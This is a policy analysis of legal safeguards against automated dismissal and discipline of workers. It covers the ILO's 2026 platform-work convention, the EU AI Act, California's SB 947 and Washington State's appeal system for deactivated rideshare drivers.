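The ILO held a meeting of experts on platform work in October 2022, and its governing body put a new standard on the agenda of its June 2025 conference. According to the ILO training presentation *Realizing Decent Work in the Platform Economy*, the conference committee agreed that year on the definitions, the scope and one provision on automated systems, the duty to inform workers, but ran out of time for the others.

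The ILO's secretariat then sent out a draft in August 2025. The draft still contained a right to "human review", which the secretariat suggested changing to "review conducted by a human being". ITUC (2025), the global trade union confederation, supported the change in its guide for unions replying to the draft. The ITUC also asked for much more, most of which is not in the final text.

| Subject | What the unions asked for in 2025 | What the conference adopted in 2026 |
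|---|---|---|
| Explanation | for any decision affecting fundamental rights, working conditions or access to work | for "significant" decisions with an adverse effect |
| Review | "conducted by a human being" | "as appropriate", with "appropriate human involvement" |
| After the review | an appeal, a reasoned reply and an effective remedy | only a general right to dispute resolution and remedies |
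| Forbidden grounds for deactivation | discriminatory or "otherwise unjustified" | discriminatory or "otherwise unlawful" |
| Workers' representatives | consultation, with the aim of a collective agreement | information |

The cuts were partly due to a general wish for a shorter text. According to the ILO, the points that governments, employers and unions raised in their replies included a call for a convention based on principles, with more flexibility for national law. In March 2026 the secretariat published a revised draft that moved some details into a non-binding recommendation.

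In May, three organisations objected to the draft in Privacy International's *Joint Civil Society comments on the draft Convention supplemented by a Recommendation* (2026). They asked for notice before a deactivation, a written explanation at the time without any request, and a pause in the deactivation until any human review was over. The pause would have mattered most to workers with no savings, who could have kept earning during the review. The convention contains none of the three. The recommendation was still pending when the conference ended, according to Derechos Digitales' *New ILO convention recognizes AI as a tool for labor management* (2026), so the details that negotiators had moved out of the convention were not even in a non-binding text.

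De Stefano reports that Articles 14, 15 and 17 came out of closed-door talks between the employers' and workers' spokespersons, held in the presence of the committee's chair. The public record therefore shows the wording from before and after the talks, but not exactly who proposed "appropriate human involvement" or what either side gave up for it. Governments had little chance to comment. In its closing statement, *ILC114* (2026), the European Union called the convention a crucial step but said that it "deeply" regretted the procedure, since governments would have to ratify and implement the result.

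Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, reports that the employers objected in general to "regulating technology". They argued that it was outside the ILO's mandate, could slow innovation, and intruded on companies' operations and intellectual property. The United States was among the governments that supported them. Given these objections, any article on automated decisions was a concession by the employers.

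They also wanted a text that countries would ratify. In Chambers and Partners' *Shaping the future of work*, a lawyer who attended with the British employers says they worked hard to have the convention distinguish employees from the self-employed. The lawyer's example is the minimum wage, which employers did not want to owe self-employed people. But Article 15 has a similar qualification, which lets states take employment status into account when they give workers explanations and reviews. De Stefano accepts that states can adapt these rights for the self-employed, but not that they can withhold them.

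The World Employment Confederation, the employment agencies' global federation, seemed fairly content. Its *ILO Reaches Compromise on Digital Platform Work* (2026) repeats participants' description of a "balanced compromise" but notes that the agencies did not get everything they wanted.

### What the phrase might require

De Stefano argues that "review" in Article 15 must mean meaningful review by a person who can assess the decision, consider the worker's account, examine the facts and reverse the outcome. Rerunning the software with the same data and logic would normally produce the same result, so it would not help the worker.

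This reading fits the article's purpose, but the wording supports it less, because the negotiators had a draft that said "human review" and adopted something vaguer. A platform could argue that they did so deliberately, and that having one employee supervise the software that answers complaints is "appropriate" involvement. De Stefano, who assisted the workers' side and wrote a model convention for the ITUC, has a stake in the question. But the talks were private, so platforms can't cite a record of anyone agreeing to automated reviews either.

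The change from "unjustified" to "unlawful" could matter just as much. If a deactivation must be justified, the platform needs a good reason for it, but if it must only be lawful, the worker has to find a rule that the platform broke. De Stefano reads "unlawful" broadly enough to include arbitrary or groundless deactivations, because they violate legal principles such as good faith. That reading may work in much of continental Europe, but English contract law, for example, has no general duty of good faith. The ITUC had also asked the ILO to mention restrictions on accounts alongside suspensions, but the final text does not, which weakens De Stefano's argument that the text covers hidden downgrading anyway.

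Even on the generous reading, this is a weaker promise than the one in the ILO commission's 2019 report, which wanted human beings to take the final decisions affecting work. The convention lets software close an account and makes the worker ask for a person afterwards. In the earlier example of 1,000 dismissal flags, 100 were wrong, and a reviewer who checked every file corrected 40 of them. If only half of the wrongly flagged workers ask for a review, and the reviewer is no better than before, the number of corrections is

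100 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 20.

Workers who ask for a review might do better than this, because they can tell the reviewer about the faulty phone or the closed road. But she would have to get 80 per cent of their cases right to correct 40 errors again. Workers who never ask, perhaps because they cannot read the message or have already found other work, stay dismissed however good she is.

The best defence of the weaker promise is that many countries had no rule at all. The ILO counted fewer than 30 laws specifically on platform work in 2024 and more than 80 by 2026, and most of its 187 member states still have to decide what their laws will contain. The convention also sets a minimum, so a country that already requires a human to make the decision can ratify it without lowering its own standard.

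### Who will ratify it

The convention binds only the states that ratify it. It comes into force 12 months after the ILO has registered two ratifications, and for each state that ratifies later, 12 months after that state's ratification is registered. Because it was adopted in June 2026, it could not bind any state before June 2027. The ILO's constitution requires every member government to put a new convention before its parliament or other competent authority, normally within a year, but no country has to ratify it.

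The conference adopted the convention by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Bot Populi reports that the governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against it and 14 others abstained, including those of Australia, Canada, India, Japan and the United Kingdom. Derechos Digitales also lists Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Panama and Paraguay among the abstainers. Each country has four votes, two for its government, one for employers and one for workers. If both delegates of each of these governments voted, they account for 4 of the votes against and 28 of the abstentions. Employers' and workers' delegates then cast at most 12 of the votes against and abstentions combined, so most employers' delegates did not oppose the final text.

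In *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*, Littler, a law firm that represents employers, considers ratification unlikely in the United States and more likely elsewhere, including in many European countries. The convention may therefore come into force first where it adds least. A courier in the EU will have a right to a human decision on her suspension without the convention, once her state has implemented the directive. A driver in Texas, where Human Rights Watch found many mistaken deactivations, would gain more from even a weak right to a review, but will probably have to get it from American law.

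After consulting employers and unions, a ratifying state can also exclude "limited categories" of platforms or workers if applying the convention to them would raise serious problems. The state must also protect platforms' "commercially sensitive information". Derechos Digitales fears that companies will use this clause to keep their algorithms secret, and points out that the convention doesn't require states to weigh secrecy against workers' rights. The EU's Court of Justice has dealt with the same conflict by having an authority or court see the information and weigh the competing interests. A state could adopt that solution when it implements the convention, but it doesn't have to.

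### The same software in an ordinary workplace

A delivery company might use one program to score both the self-employed couriers on its app and the employees in its warehouse. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* starts from cases like this, where workers face comparable automated control but have different safeguards. It examines whether the convention, which does not apply to conventional workplaces, could still serve as a benchmark for them.

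In the EU, the GDPR's right to human intervention will not help the warehouse employee if a manager plays a real part in her dismissal. The other relevant EU law, the 2024 AI Act, classes AI as high-risk if an employer uses it to recruit people, decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks based on someone's behaviour or traits, or monitor and evaluate performance.

Article 14 of the Act mainly requires the company that makes the system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stop it, and disregard or reverse what it produces. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, though awareness was not enough to prevent it among the professionals in the European Commission's hiring experiment.

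Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The requirement of support could be the most useful, because it gives a regulator grounds to ask whether an overseer has enough time and staff. Before using a high-risk system at work, the employer must also inform the affected workers and their representatives.

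These duties concern how the system is run, and an employer can meet them without anyone reviewing a particular worker's case. The Act does require a check on each decision for one use of AI, which is identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the Act has no equivalent rule for dismissals.

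Suppose the warehouse employee learns that her employer's overseer had no training and no power to change a score. She can complain to the authority that enforces the Act, which can fine the employer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Under Article 86, she can also ask the employer to explain the system's role in the decision. But the Act gives her no right to be heard or to have the decision reviewed or reversed. For that she needs her country's employment law, where the overseer's lack of training might be useful evidence. The Act also does not forbid the employer to dismiss an overseer for overriding the system too often.

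She will also have to wait, because the EU has postponed the duties for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Even then, the duties generally won't cover a system already on the market before that date until its design changes significantly. The Act also covers only AI, so it doesn't apply to an employer that uses a simple spreadsheet formula to dismiss people.

### The European Parliament's request and the Quality Jobs Act

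In December 2025 the European Parliament formally asked the Commission to propose a directive on algorithmic management for workers in general. The Parliament wanted a human to make any decision to hire or dismiss someone, renew a contract, change pay or impose discipline. This is close to the ILO commission's idea from 2019, and goes further than a review on request. But the Parliament cannot introduce EU legislation itself, and the Commission may refuse such a request if it gives reasons.

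The Commission chose to deal with the subject in its planned Quality Jobs Act. It must consult employers' organisations and unions twice before proposing social legislation, and it opened the second round in July 2026. On 30 November, Aloisi and De Stefano wrote that Commission vice-president Roxana Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt the Act in early December, with a chapter on algorithmic management. The Commission had not yet published a proposal, so there was no official wording on human review.

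Small differences in that wording will determine how well the chapter protects workers. If it requires a human to make dismissal decisions, a worker can't be dismissed until someone decides, whereas if it only lets her request a review, she is out of work while she waits. If it covers only decisions that software makes alone, most employers will be able to say that a manager was involved. And if it provides for a review but doesn't specify who conducts it, the employer will choose the reviewer.

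If the Commission adopts a proposal, the Parliament and the member states will still have to agree on a text, and if it is a directive, each state will then have to write it into national law. The Platform Work Directive took almost five years to go from the Commission's proposal, in December 2021, to the deadline for national laws, which most governments missed. At the same pace, warehouse employees would get their new rights around the end of 2031.

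### An outside reviewer, and the employers' objections

Aloisi and De Stefano want the Act to guarantee independent human review, alongside risk assessments and a ban on intrusive surveillance. They also want employers to stay responsible for software they buy. Otherwise, an employer could tell a worker who has won her review that only the supplier can change the score.

Under the ILO's Termination of Employment Convention of 1982, employees who consider their dismissal unjustified can appeal to "an impartial body", such as a court or an arbitrator. Employers must also generally let employees answer allegations about their conduct or performance before dismissing them. Fewer than 40 countries have ratified the convention, though many others have labour courts or tribunals with a similar role. Convention No. 193 is weaker in one respect. It requires effective dispute resolution in general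 terms, but the platform itself carries out the review under Article 15.

An outsider helps most when the worker disputes the rule itself, as when a courier objects to a platform's fraud rule or a warehouse worker objects to a parcel-picking target that nobody can meet on the night shift. But an outsider who has never seen the warehouse may need the employer's help even to understand what the score measures.

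BusinessEurope, the federation of Europe's national employers' organisations, considers existing EU law sufficient. Employers might argue that an employee who loses her job to a bad score can usually already go before a judge, and that it is too early to add another reviewer when the AI Act's main duties for employers have not started to apply. This is a fair point about dismissal, but a weaker one about the decisions that lead up to it. A tribunal seldom hears about a warning, a bad rating or a lost shift, and when it hears about the dismissal months later, the employer holds most of the evidence about the software.

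Another objection is breadth. Under the OECD's wide definition, even a firm that uses only a scheduling tool is using algorithmic management. Having an outside reviewer check every change to a rota would be slow and expensive, especially for small firms. There is little direct evidence on what such rules cost. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved job quality. But the experiment tested consultation in only a few firms, and an outside reviewer might cost more or achieve less.

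The legislators could limit the cost by reserving the outside reviewer for dismissals and formal discipline. In the four EU countries the OECD surveyed, only 4 per cent of firms had a tool to sanction poor performance, so a rule about automated sanctions would burden very few firms and help very few workers. The rule would not cover a manager who reads a low score and writes the dismissal letter himself, unless it also applied to decisions that software only supports.

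## California's 2026 law on automated firing and discipline

Between August 2017 and September 2018, Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers at its warehouse in Baltimore, Maryland, for inefficiency. That was roughly a tenth of the workforce there, according to CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers*. One dismissed worker complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' right to organise. A lawyer for Amazon replied in a letter that the company's system tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors" (Lecher, 2019, *Amazon letter shows company uses an automated system to monitor & terminate*).

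Amazon told Lecher that supervisors could override the process. KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* reports that the company then said its own lawyer had got the facts wrong and that it was trying to correct the record with the board. According to KUOW, the letter said that software recorded "time off task", the minutes in which a worker scanned no packages, and that managers asked workers about the gaps each day. A manager who accepted the explanation could stop the warning. But after several warnings, the letter said, the system fired the worker automatically.

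The lawyer may have had a reason to stress the automation, because an employer answering a complaint to the board wants to show that no manager singled the worker out. A rule that software applies to everybody helps show that. In Amsterdam, Uber had an incentive to play down the automation. The number of terminations that Baltimore's supervisors stopped would be better evidence than either of Amazon's accounts. Even if supervisors could stop a termination, it apparently went ahead unless someone did.

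### What SB 947 requires

From 1 July 2027, an employer that dismissed people in the way the lawyer described would break a Californian law, SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. GovBuddy, a website that tracks legislation, provides the full text in *SB 947* (2026). In *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, described it as the first such law in the United States.

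The law covers any "automated decision system" that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation, if the output assists or replaces human judgment and materially affects people. This is broader than the EU's AI Act, which does not apply to simple formulas. But the Californian definition excludes calculators and databases, so an employer might argue that a program which only adds up idle minutes is a calculator, though this would be much harder to argue if the program also recommended whom to dismiss.

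An employer's duties depend on how heavily it relies on the system when it disciplines or dismisses an employee. It may not rely "solely" on the system. If it relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision and tell the employee in writing that it has done so. The law defines neither word. The threshold for "primarily" will matter most, because an employer that keeps its reliance below it has neither duty.

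The employer may not use the output for the decision if the employer cannot corroborate it or the reviewer concludes that it is "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading". On paper, this gives the reviewer considerable power. The EU's Platform Work Directive requires platforms to give their overseers authority to override a decision, whereas in California the reviewer's adverse conclusion is enough to make the output unusable. The word "incomplete" is also broad, since nearly every score leaves out something relevant.

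However, the law prohibits only using the output, not the dismissal itself. California employers can generally dismiss an employee without giving a reason, unless a contract or another law prevents it. A manager who cannot use the score could still dismiss the worker because he thinks she is slow.

The law requires review by "a human" but does not mention training, competence, time or independence, so the manager who wants the dismissal could also corroborate it. An employer may not retaliate against employees who use their rights under the law or help to enforce it. A reviewer fired for rejecting too many scores could argue that he was helping to enforce the law, but the clause does not name reviewers, and a court might well decide that it protects only people who complain.

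### Who enforces the law

The state's Labor Commissioner may investigate, issue citations and sue, and public prosecutors may also bring cases. Employees cannot sue under the law, according to McNerney's office. During an investigation, the commissioner can order temporary relief to preserve the status quo. In principle, this could keep a worker in her job until the commissioner has looked into the dismissal, a protection the EU directive does not guarantee while a platform reviews its decision. But it would require the commissioner, who has many other cases, to act quickly.

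Once the commissioner or a prosecutor shows that an employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This puts the lesson of the Uber appeal into statute. But a drafting slip makes the clause apply to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the rest of the law refers to discipline and termination. "Deactivation" is probably left over from earlier drafts that covered app-based drivers. A court would probably read the clause to include dismissals, but an employer could contest that reading.

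A more serious weakness is that the burden of proof shifts only after somebody brings a case. The worker normally learns about the software from the employer's notice, which the employer sends only if it accepts that it relied primarily on the software. If the employer wrongly believes that it didn't, or pretends that it didn't, the worker may never learn that she has grounds for a complaint.

The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a Californian warehouse dismissed 300 people without corroborating any of the decisions, and the authorities counted one violation for each, the penalties would come to

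300 × $500 = $150,000.

The authorities might count the missing notices separately, which would double the figure. Either amount is small for a company the size of Amazon, and far less than the €825 million that the Dutch regulator fined Uber. In a civil action, they can also ask for punitive damages and lawyers' fees. *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), by the employers' law firm CDF Labor Law, includes reinstatement among the possible remedies. A few reinstatements would probably worry a large employer more than the penalties.

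### A dismissal for idle time

Suppose software in a California warehouse records that a worker went 50 minutes without a scan during one shift. She already has two warnings, and the software recommends that the company dismiss her. But her scanner had stopped working, and she spent most of that time looking for another.

An employer that lets software send dismissal letters breaks the law, because it has relied solely on the software. A supervisor's unused power to override the letter would be a poor defence, since the decision would still be based only on the software's output. If the employer instead has a manager approve each dismissal, but the manager has no complaint about the worker beyond the software's output, the employer has still relied at least primarily on the software, and someone must corroborate the decision.

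The manager opens the scanner's log and finds a gap of 50 minutes. The law allows him to corroborate the decision with either the data "collected or used to produce" the output or other relevant information, such as managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work and interviews with witnesses. The log is the data that produced the output, so he can rely on it alone.

The log can confirm to the reviewer that the software counted correctly, but it can't tell him why there were no scans, because it shows the same gap whether the worker was looking for a scanner or asleep. If the system also collected the scanner's error messages without using them in the score, he could look at those, but the law doesn't require him to.

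In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 dismissal flags were wrong. Suppose 80 of those came from faulty or misleading records and 20 from mistakes in processing good records. A reviewer who checked the same records with perfect care could correct only the 20. More training, time or courage would not help him find the other 80 unless he also looked at evidence outside those records. He would probably miss some of the 20 as well, because reviewers tend to defer to a machine's recommendation.

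*SB 947* (2026), an analysis written for legislators by the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, retells a BBC story about a Mr Diallo, whose employer's systems ended his contract, locked him out and had him escorted from the building. His manager could do nothing. The company took three weeks to discover that his previous manager, whom it had laid off, had not renewed his contract in a new computer system. The committee considered this the kind of firing that the bill was meant to prevent. Yet a reviewer who consulted the same system would have found an expired contract and could have corroborated the dismissal in good faith. A call to Diallo's current manager would have exposed the mistake.

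The warehouse worker receives a notice when the company tells her she is dismissed. The notice must state that the company relied primarily on an automated system, that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and that the company may not retaliate against her. It must also say whom she can contact. It does not have to mention the 50 minutes or give any other reason for the dismissal. To learn about the 50 minutes, she has to ask for a description of her data. That description must be "meaningful" and "objective" but does not have to include the log itself.

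She can then tell the contact person about the scanner. But the contact person's only task under the law is to give her more information, and the company has no duty to reconsider. The ban on using a misleading output applies when an employer makes a decision, and this employer has already made its decision. SB 947 contains no right of appeal, so the law does not clearly require the company to take her back, even if everyone there now agrees that the scanner was broken. The EU directive would give a courier in her position written reasons and a right to a review.

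Her remaining option is the Labor Commissioner. She could argue that corroborating something normally means supporting it with further evidence, and that a log cannot corroborate itself. This is a sensible reading, but the law expressly allows the use of the data behind the output, and the manager did look at them, so the employer would probably win.

SB 947 does help her in one way, because it also covers discipline, which should include formal warnings. In the process that Amazon's lawyer described, the dismissal followed from the warnings, so an early mistake could lead to a worker losing her job months later. Under the bill, the employer would have to corroborate each of her two earlier warnings when it gave them, while people might still remember what had happened on the shift.

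### How the independent investigation disappeared

For most of 2026, the bill required much more of the reviewer. McNerney had first tried in 2025 with SB 7, which passed both houses. SB 7 would have required employers to give detailed notice before using automated systems for hiring or employment decisions, according to Fox Rothschild's *Employment Bills to Watch in the Next Two Weeks* (2025).

Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October 2025. *SB 947* (2026), an analysis of the new bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reproduces the first part of his veto message. He shared the concern that unregulated systems could harm workers, but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses that used even the most innocuous tools. He also thought the limits on customer ratings were too broad, because employers can use ratings to reward good staff. He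 wanted to see how well the state's new privacy regulations worked before signing another law on dismissals. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, welcomed the veto and said business leaders were ready to work on something more "targeted".

McNerney's second bill dropped the advance notice requirement and no longer covered job applicants, but it was stricter than the first in other respects. According to the Senate committee's analysis, the March 2026 draft restored the ban on relying mainly on customer ratings, which Newsom had singled out five months earlier. It also required an "independent investigation" of dismissals, even if the system had only assisted with them. *SB 947* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment, describes the early June draft, which was already narrower.

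| | Draft of March 2026 | Draft of early June 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a human must check | the system "assists" | the employer "primarily relies" on it | the employer "primarily relies" on it |
| What the human must do | investigate independently and compile evidence | investigate independently and compile evidence | corroborate, if need be with the same data |
| Who has the rights | employees and contractors | employees and contractors | employees |
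| What the worker can obtain | a copy of her data, the output and the supporting evidence | a copy of her data, the output and the supporting evidence | a description of her data |
| Can she sue? | yes | yes | no |

The requirement for an independent investigation stayed in the bill longer than most other provisions employers disliked. It was still in the draft that the Assembly's privacy committee considered on 23 June, after the ban on customer ratings had been removed. The news site Allwork.Space describes a later version, with a starting date of July 2027, that still required the reviewer to investigate independently. The legislature gave its final approval on 31 August, so the requirement seems to have been dropped late in the process.

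McNerney's descriptions of the bill also changed. When the Senate first passed it, his office said in *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) that it would require "independent verification". The release of 31 August says only "verification". It also says that employers must provide verification when they use a system to "assist" with a decision. That was true of the bill in March, but not of the text the legislature had just approved.

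An independent investigation would not have guaranteed the warehouse worker a fair hearing, since none of the drafts required an investigator from outside the company or interviews with witnesses. But a manager who had read only the log would have struggled to claim that he had investigated anything, let alone independently. The worker could also have obtained the evidence he compiled, seen that it was only the log, and taken that to court herself. Each of these changes weakened her position, and together they leave the quality of the check almost entirely to the employer.

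### Human involvement in the privacy regulations

The regulations that Newsom mentioned come from the California Privacy Protection Agency. Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act* explains that they cover notice, access to information and a right to opt out of automated decisions. They apply to contractors as well as employees, because the state's consumer privacy act has covered both since 2023. The regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses that already use automated systems for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decision-making.

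These rules apply when technology replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it because no human is involved. Under the regulations, a human is involved only if they know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision, review and analyse the output along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. This test is close to the one Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, and it requires considerably more than SB 947 does.

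The manager who read only the scanner's log might therefore satisfy SB 947 but not the privacy regulations' test for human involvement. He corroborated the decision with data that SB 947 allows, but he ignored the worker's explanation and the repair records. Those were surely relevant, so he was arguably not "involved." If so, the employer should have told the worker about the system before using it, and either let her opt out or let her appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision.

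A worker may have rights to advance notice and an appeal under regulations that most people would not think to consult when they lose their job. SB 947 leaves these rights in place for businesses that the privacy act covers. The regulations also give employers a reason to review decisions properly, since a business is exempt from these duties if its managers are really involved. However, as with Article 22 of the GDPR, the business is the first to judge whether its own managers are involved enough, and a worker who receives no notice has little reason to question that judgment.

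The Senate committee asked what gap SB 947 would fill if these regulations already existed. One gap is that the privacy act applies only to certain businesses, which leaves out public agencies and many small firms, while SB 947 covers public and private employers of every size. SB 947 also applies when a manager is fully involved, if the employer still relies primarily on the software. A competent manager who considers everything and then gives most weight to the software's score has to send a notice under SB 947 but has no duties under the privacy regulations.

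### A collective agreement can replace the law

SB 947 does not apply to workers and employers under a collective agreement that waives the law "in clear and unambiguous terms", sets out pay and working conditions, and provides "protection from algorithmic management". The law does not define this protection or require it to be as strong as the rights it replaces.

A strong union could use the waiver to trade the statutory notice for better protection, such as the independent investigation that the legislature removed, or a rule that no warning counts until a union representative has heard the worker's side. A weak union might settle for higher pay and a vague promise of fairness. The law contains no procedure for checking whether the promised protection works, so a member fired because of a broken scanner would depend on whatever the union had negotiated.

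California's cities and counties objected to the waiver for other reasons. In a letter quoted by the Senate committee, they argued that it could bring essential systems, such as those in hospitals, into pay negotiations. They also thought that a detailed law would leave unions and employers with less to bargain over. The objection about hospitals seems exaggerated, because an employer that doesn't want to negotiate over its software can comply with the law. Their stronger point is that many public employees can already appeal personnel decisions under their collective agreements. For those employees, SB 947 adds notice and corroboration requirements to an appeal procedure that may already protect them better than either.

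Most warehouse workers have no such agreement. KUOW reported in 2019 that the retail union trying to organise Amazon's warehouses had not signed any contracts there. Workers without a union cannot lose their rights through the waiver, but they also have nobody to negotiate a better reviewer for them.

### The unions' case and the employers' case

The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a website for job seekers. In it, 60 per cent of managers used AI for important decisions about workers, including dismissals, and a fifth of those managers let AI make final decisions without human input. This figure isn't comparable with the 2 per cent of decisions that European companies described as fully automated, because it counts managers rather than decisions, including any manager who once let software settle a pay rise. The federation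 also said that speed quotas at Amazon's warehouses had led workers to skip bathroom breaks.

SB 947 would do little about the quotas themselves, because a reviewer would have to corroborate the output but not consider whether the target was reasonable. Amazon told Lecher that it changed its rates only when more than 75 per cent of a warehouse's workers were meeting their goals. A manager checking a scanner's log has no reason to consider that rule. A separate 2021 California law limits quotas that interfere with breaks and safety.

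Employers' associations, led by the chamber of commerce, said they understood the worry about people losing their jobs solely because of automated tools, but thought the bill went far beyond it. They complained that the March draft treated a system the same way whether it contributed 1 per cent or 99 per cent of a decision. That was a fair criticism, and the word "primarily" addresses it. But employers now judge for themselves whether a decision relies primarily on a system, at least until an official asks about it.

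They also called the independent investigation unnecessary and burdensome. The Baltimore figures give a rough estimate of the burden. The site dismissed about 300 of its roughly 3,000 workers in 13 months, or about 23 a month. If each investigation took an hour, including a conversation with the worker, the whole site would need about three working days a month, which is a modest burden. Warnings are presumably much more common, and investigating every one could be a real burden, especially for a small firm. The legislature could have kept the investigation for dismissals and allowed the lighter check for warnings, but it applied the lighter check to both.

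The associations' objection to disclosing evidence is more reasonable. A dismissal file may contain what colleagues said in confidence, and witnesses might say less if they expected the worker to read it. But that concern doesn't justify withholding a scanner's log, which contains no confidential statements. The final law requires only a description of the data in either case.

Employers may do more than the law requires. CDF Labor Law told its clients that a manager "will need to" review evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews, although the law lists these only as possibilities. It also recommended that a trained person do the review and document it. An employer that follows this advice will have records to show the Labor Commissioner, and its reviewers will at least sometimes hear about problems such as a broken scanner. The state may have trouble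 checking employers that ignore the advice. The Assembly's labour committee reported in June that enforcement would probably cost the Department of Industrial Relations at least millions of dollars a year.

Uber and Lyft objected to including contractors. They argued that drivers already had an appeals procedure under Proposition 22, a voter-approved ballot measure, and that a 2025 law on drivers' unions required the companies to negotiate over deactivations. They said a detailed statute would replace those negotiations with fixed rules. One of the federation's main examples had been Amazon's Flex drivers, who deliver parcels as contractors. According to the federation, the app penalises them for delays caused by a traffic jam or a locked gate and can dismiss them automatically. The final law covers only employees, so it does not protect Flex drivers or those who drive for Uber and Lyft as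 contractors.

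## Deactivation appeals in which drivers have a representative

In Washington State, if Uber or Lyft closes a contract driver's account, the driver can usually appeal to a panel with a neutral member, and an organisation that the company is not allowed to control will argue the driver's case. Neither SB 947 nor the EU directive guarantees this right.

The right comes from House Bill 2076, a 2022 law that Uber, Lyft and the drivers' organisation Drivers Union all supported. It replaced a Seattle scheme that began in July 2021, and most of what researchers know about the results comes from that scheme's first 18 months.

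### How the state pays for the drivers' side

The law provides for a Driver Resource Center, which helps drivers and represents them in appeals. The current rules are in the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 1332* (2025), which amended the 2022 law from July 2026. The Center must be a non-profit organisation that drivers can join and that has already represented drivers in deactivation appeals. Ride-hailing companies may not fund, control or excessively influence it.

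Under the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 49.46.310*, the state's labour department chooses the organisation by competition and may keep up to 10 per cent of the Center's fund for its own costs. Drivers Union, which is affiliated with a local branch of the Teamsters (a large American union), won the contract. Few competitors can have had as much of the required experience, because Drivers Union had run Seattle's scheme. The first contract was worth $5.4 million over two years, for an estimated 85,000 drivers, according to Insurance Journal's *Washington Selects Operator for Rideshare Driver Resource Center* (2022).

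Since July 2024 companies have had to collect a fee for the Center, initially 15 cents a trip and adjusted each year for inflation. The law treats the fee as the passengers' money, so it doesn't count as company funding. The Center's income therefore doesn't depend on its relations with Uber, though it does depend on the state, which can give the contract to someone else.

The Center also has a good deal of power over drivers, because it both represents them and negotiates the appeal procedure with each company. In October 2023 someone filed a charge that Drivers Union had failed in its duty of fair representation. The labour board dismissed the charge in May 2024, according to the case record, NLRB's *Driver's Union (Uber)* (2023).

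### From the notice to the panel

When a company blocks a driver for at least three days in a row, its notice must give the reason, the rule she broke and anything she can do to put it right, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*. The notice must also tell her that the Driver Resource Center may be able to represent her. If the Center asks, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and hand over the information behind it, though it may redact personal details and withhold confidential communications. If she contests the explanation, the two sides have 30 days to settle informally.

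In Washington, the company first reviews its own decision to deactivate a driver, and the driver's representative can only argue with it. If they can't agree, the case goes to a panel whose neutral member both sides have accepted. The panel can make a binding decision and award lost earnings. It applies a "just cause" standard, which in American labour law broadly means that the employer needs a good reason and must have treated the worker fairly. A company in Washington can therefore lose simply because its reason was not good enough, whereas the EU directive requires a correction only if a suspension infringed the courier's rights.

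Each company must negotiate its own version of this procedure with the Center. If they fail to agree, arbitrators settle the terms. The state must approve the result, and it approved Uber's in September 2023. The department's announcement, *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement* (2023), says Uber's agreement covers an estimated 35,000 drivers and gives the company two weeks to answer requests for information.

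Many of the most serious cases never reach the panel because the law excludes any deactivation "related to an allegation" of discrimination, harassment, assault or deliberate fraud. The allegation doesn't have to be true, or even plausible. Uber had accused the drivers in the Amsterdam case of fraud, so in Washington it could have argued that they had no right to this appeal. An allegation of drink or drugs rules out an appeal only during an active investigation of up to ten working days.

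A driver's right to appeal can therefore depend on how the company labels the case. Washington State regulation *WAC 296-128-99100* requires each agreement to include a quick way to decide whether a deactivation qualifies for appeal.

### What a representative can find out

*FareShare* (Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Drivers Union handles a case. A field representative interviews the driver for up to an hour, often in the driver's own language, and collects messages, emails and earnings records. The lawyers then ask the company for its reasons. Most cases end in a negotiated settlement.

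Drivers Union's *2021 Annual Narrative Report* describes three cases from the Seattle scheme. In one, a couple from Gambia had bought a $50,000 car so that both could drive full-time in shifts. The company deactivated the account for "fraudulent documents" because a mechanic had written the wrong model year on an inspection form. The couple sent a corrected form and appealed on their own, but the company replied that its decision was final. After Drivers Union took up the case, the company reactivated the account and apologised.

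The second driver lost his account over an incident on a weekday. Once Drivers Union's lawyers found out the date, he could show that he had been driving only at weekends. The third driver spent five months trying to get an answer before the company told him that customers had complained. When Drivers Union asked for the information behind the decision, the real cause turned out to be a problem with his documents.

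Drivers Union chose these cases for a report to the city that funded it, so they are presumably among its best. But they show why an explanation is more useful to a driver when someone can check it.

Drivers Union also dealt with a problem that affected many drivers at once. During the pandemic, it realised that King County had in effect stopped processing drivers' permits for four months, and it helped secure a temporary halt to permit checks at the airport.

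### How many drivers get their accounts back

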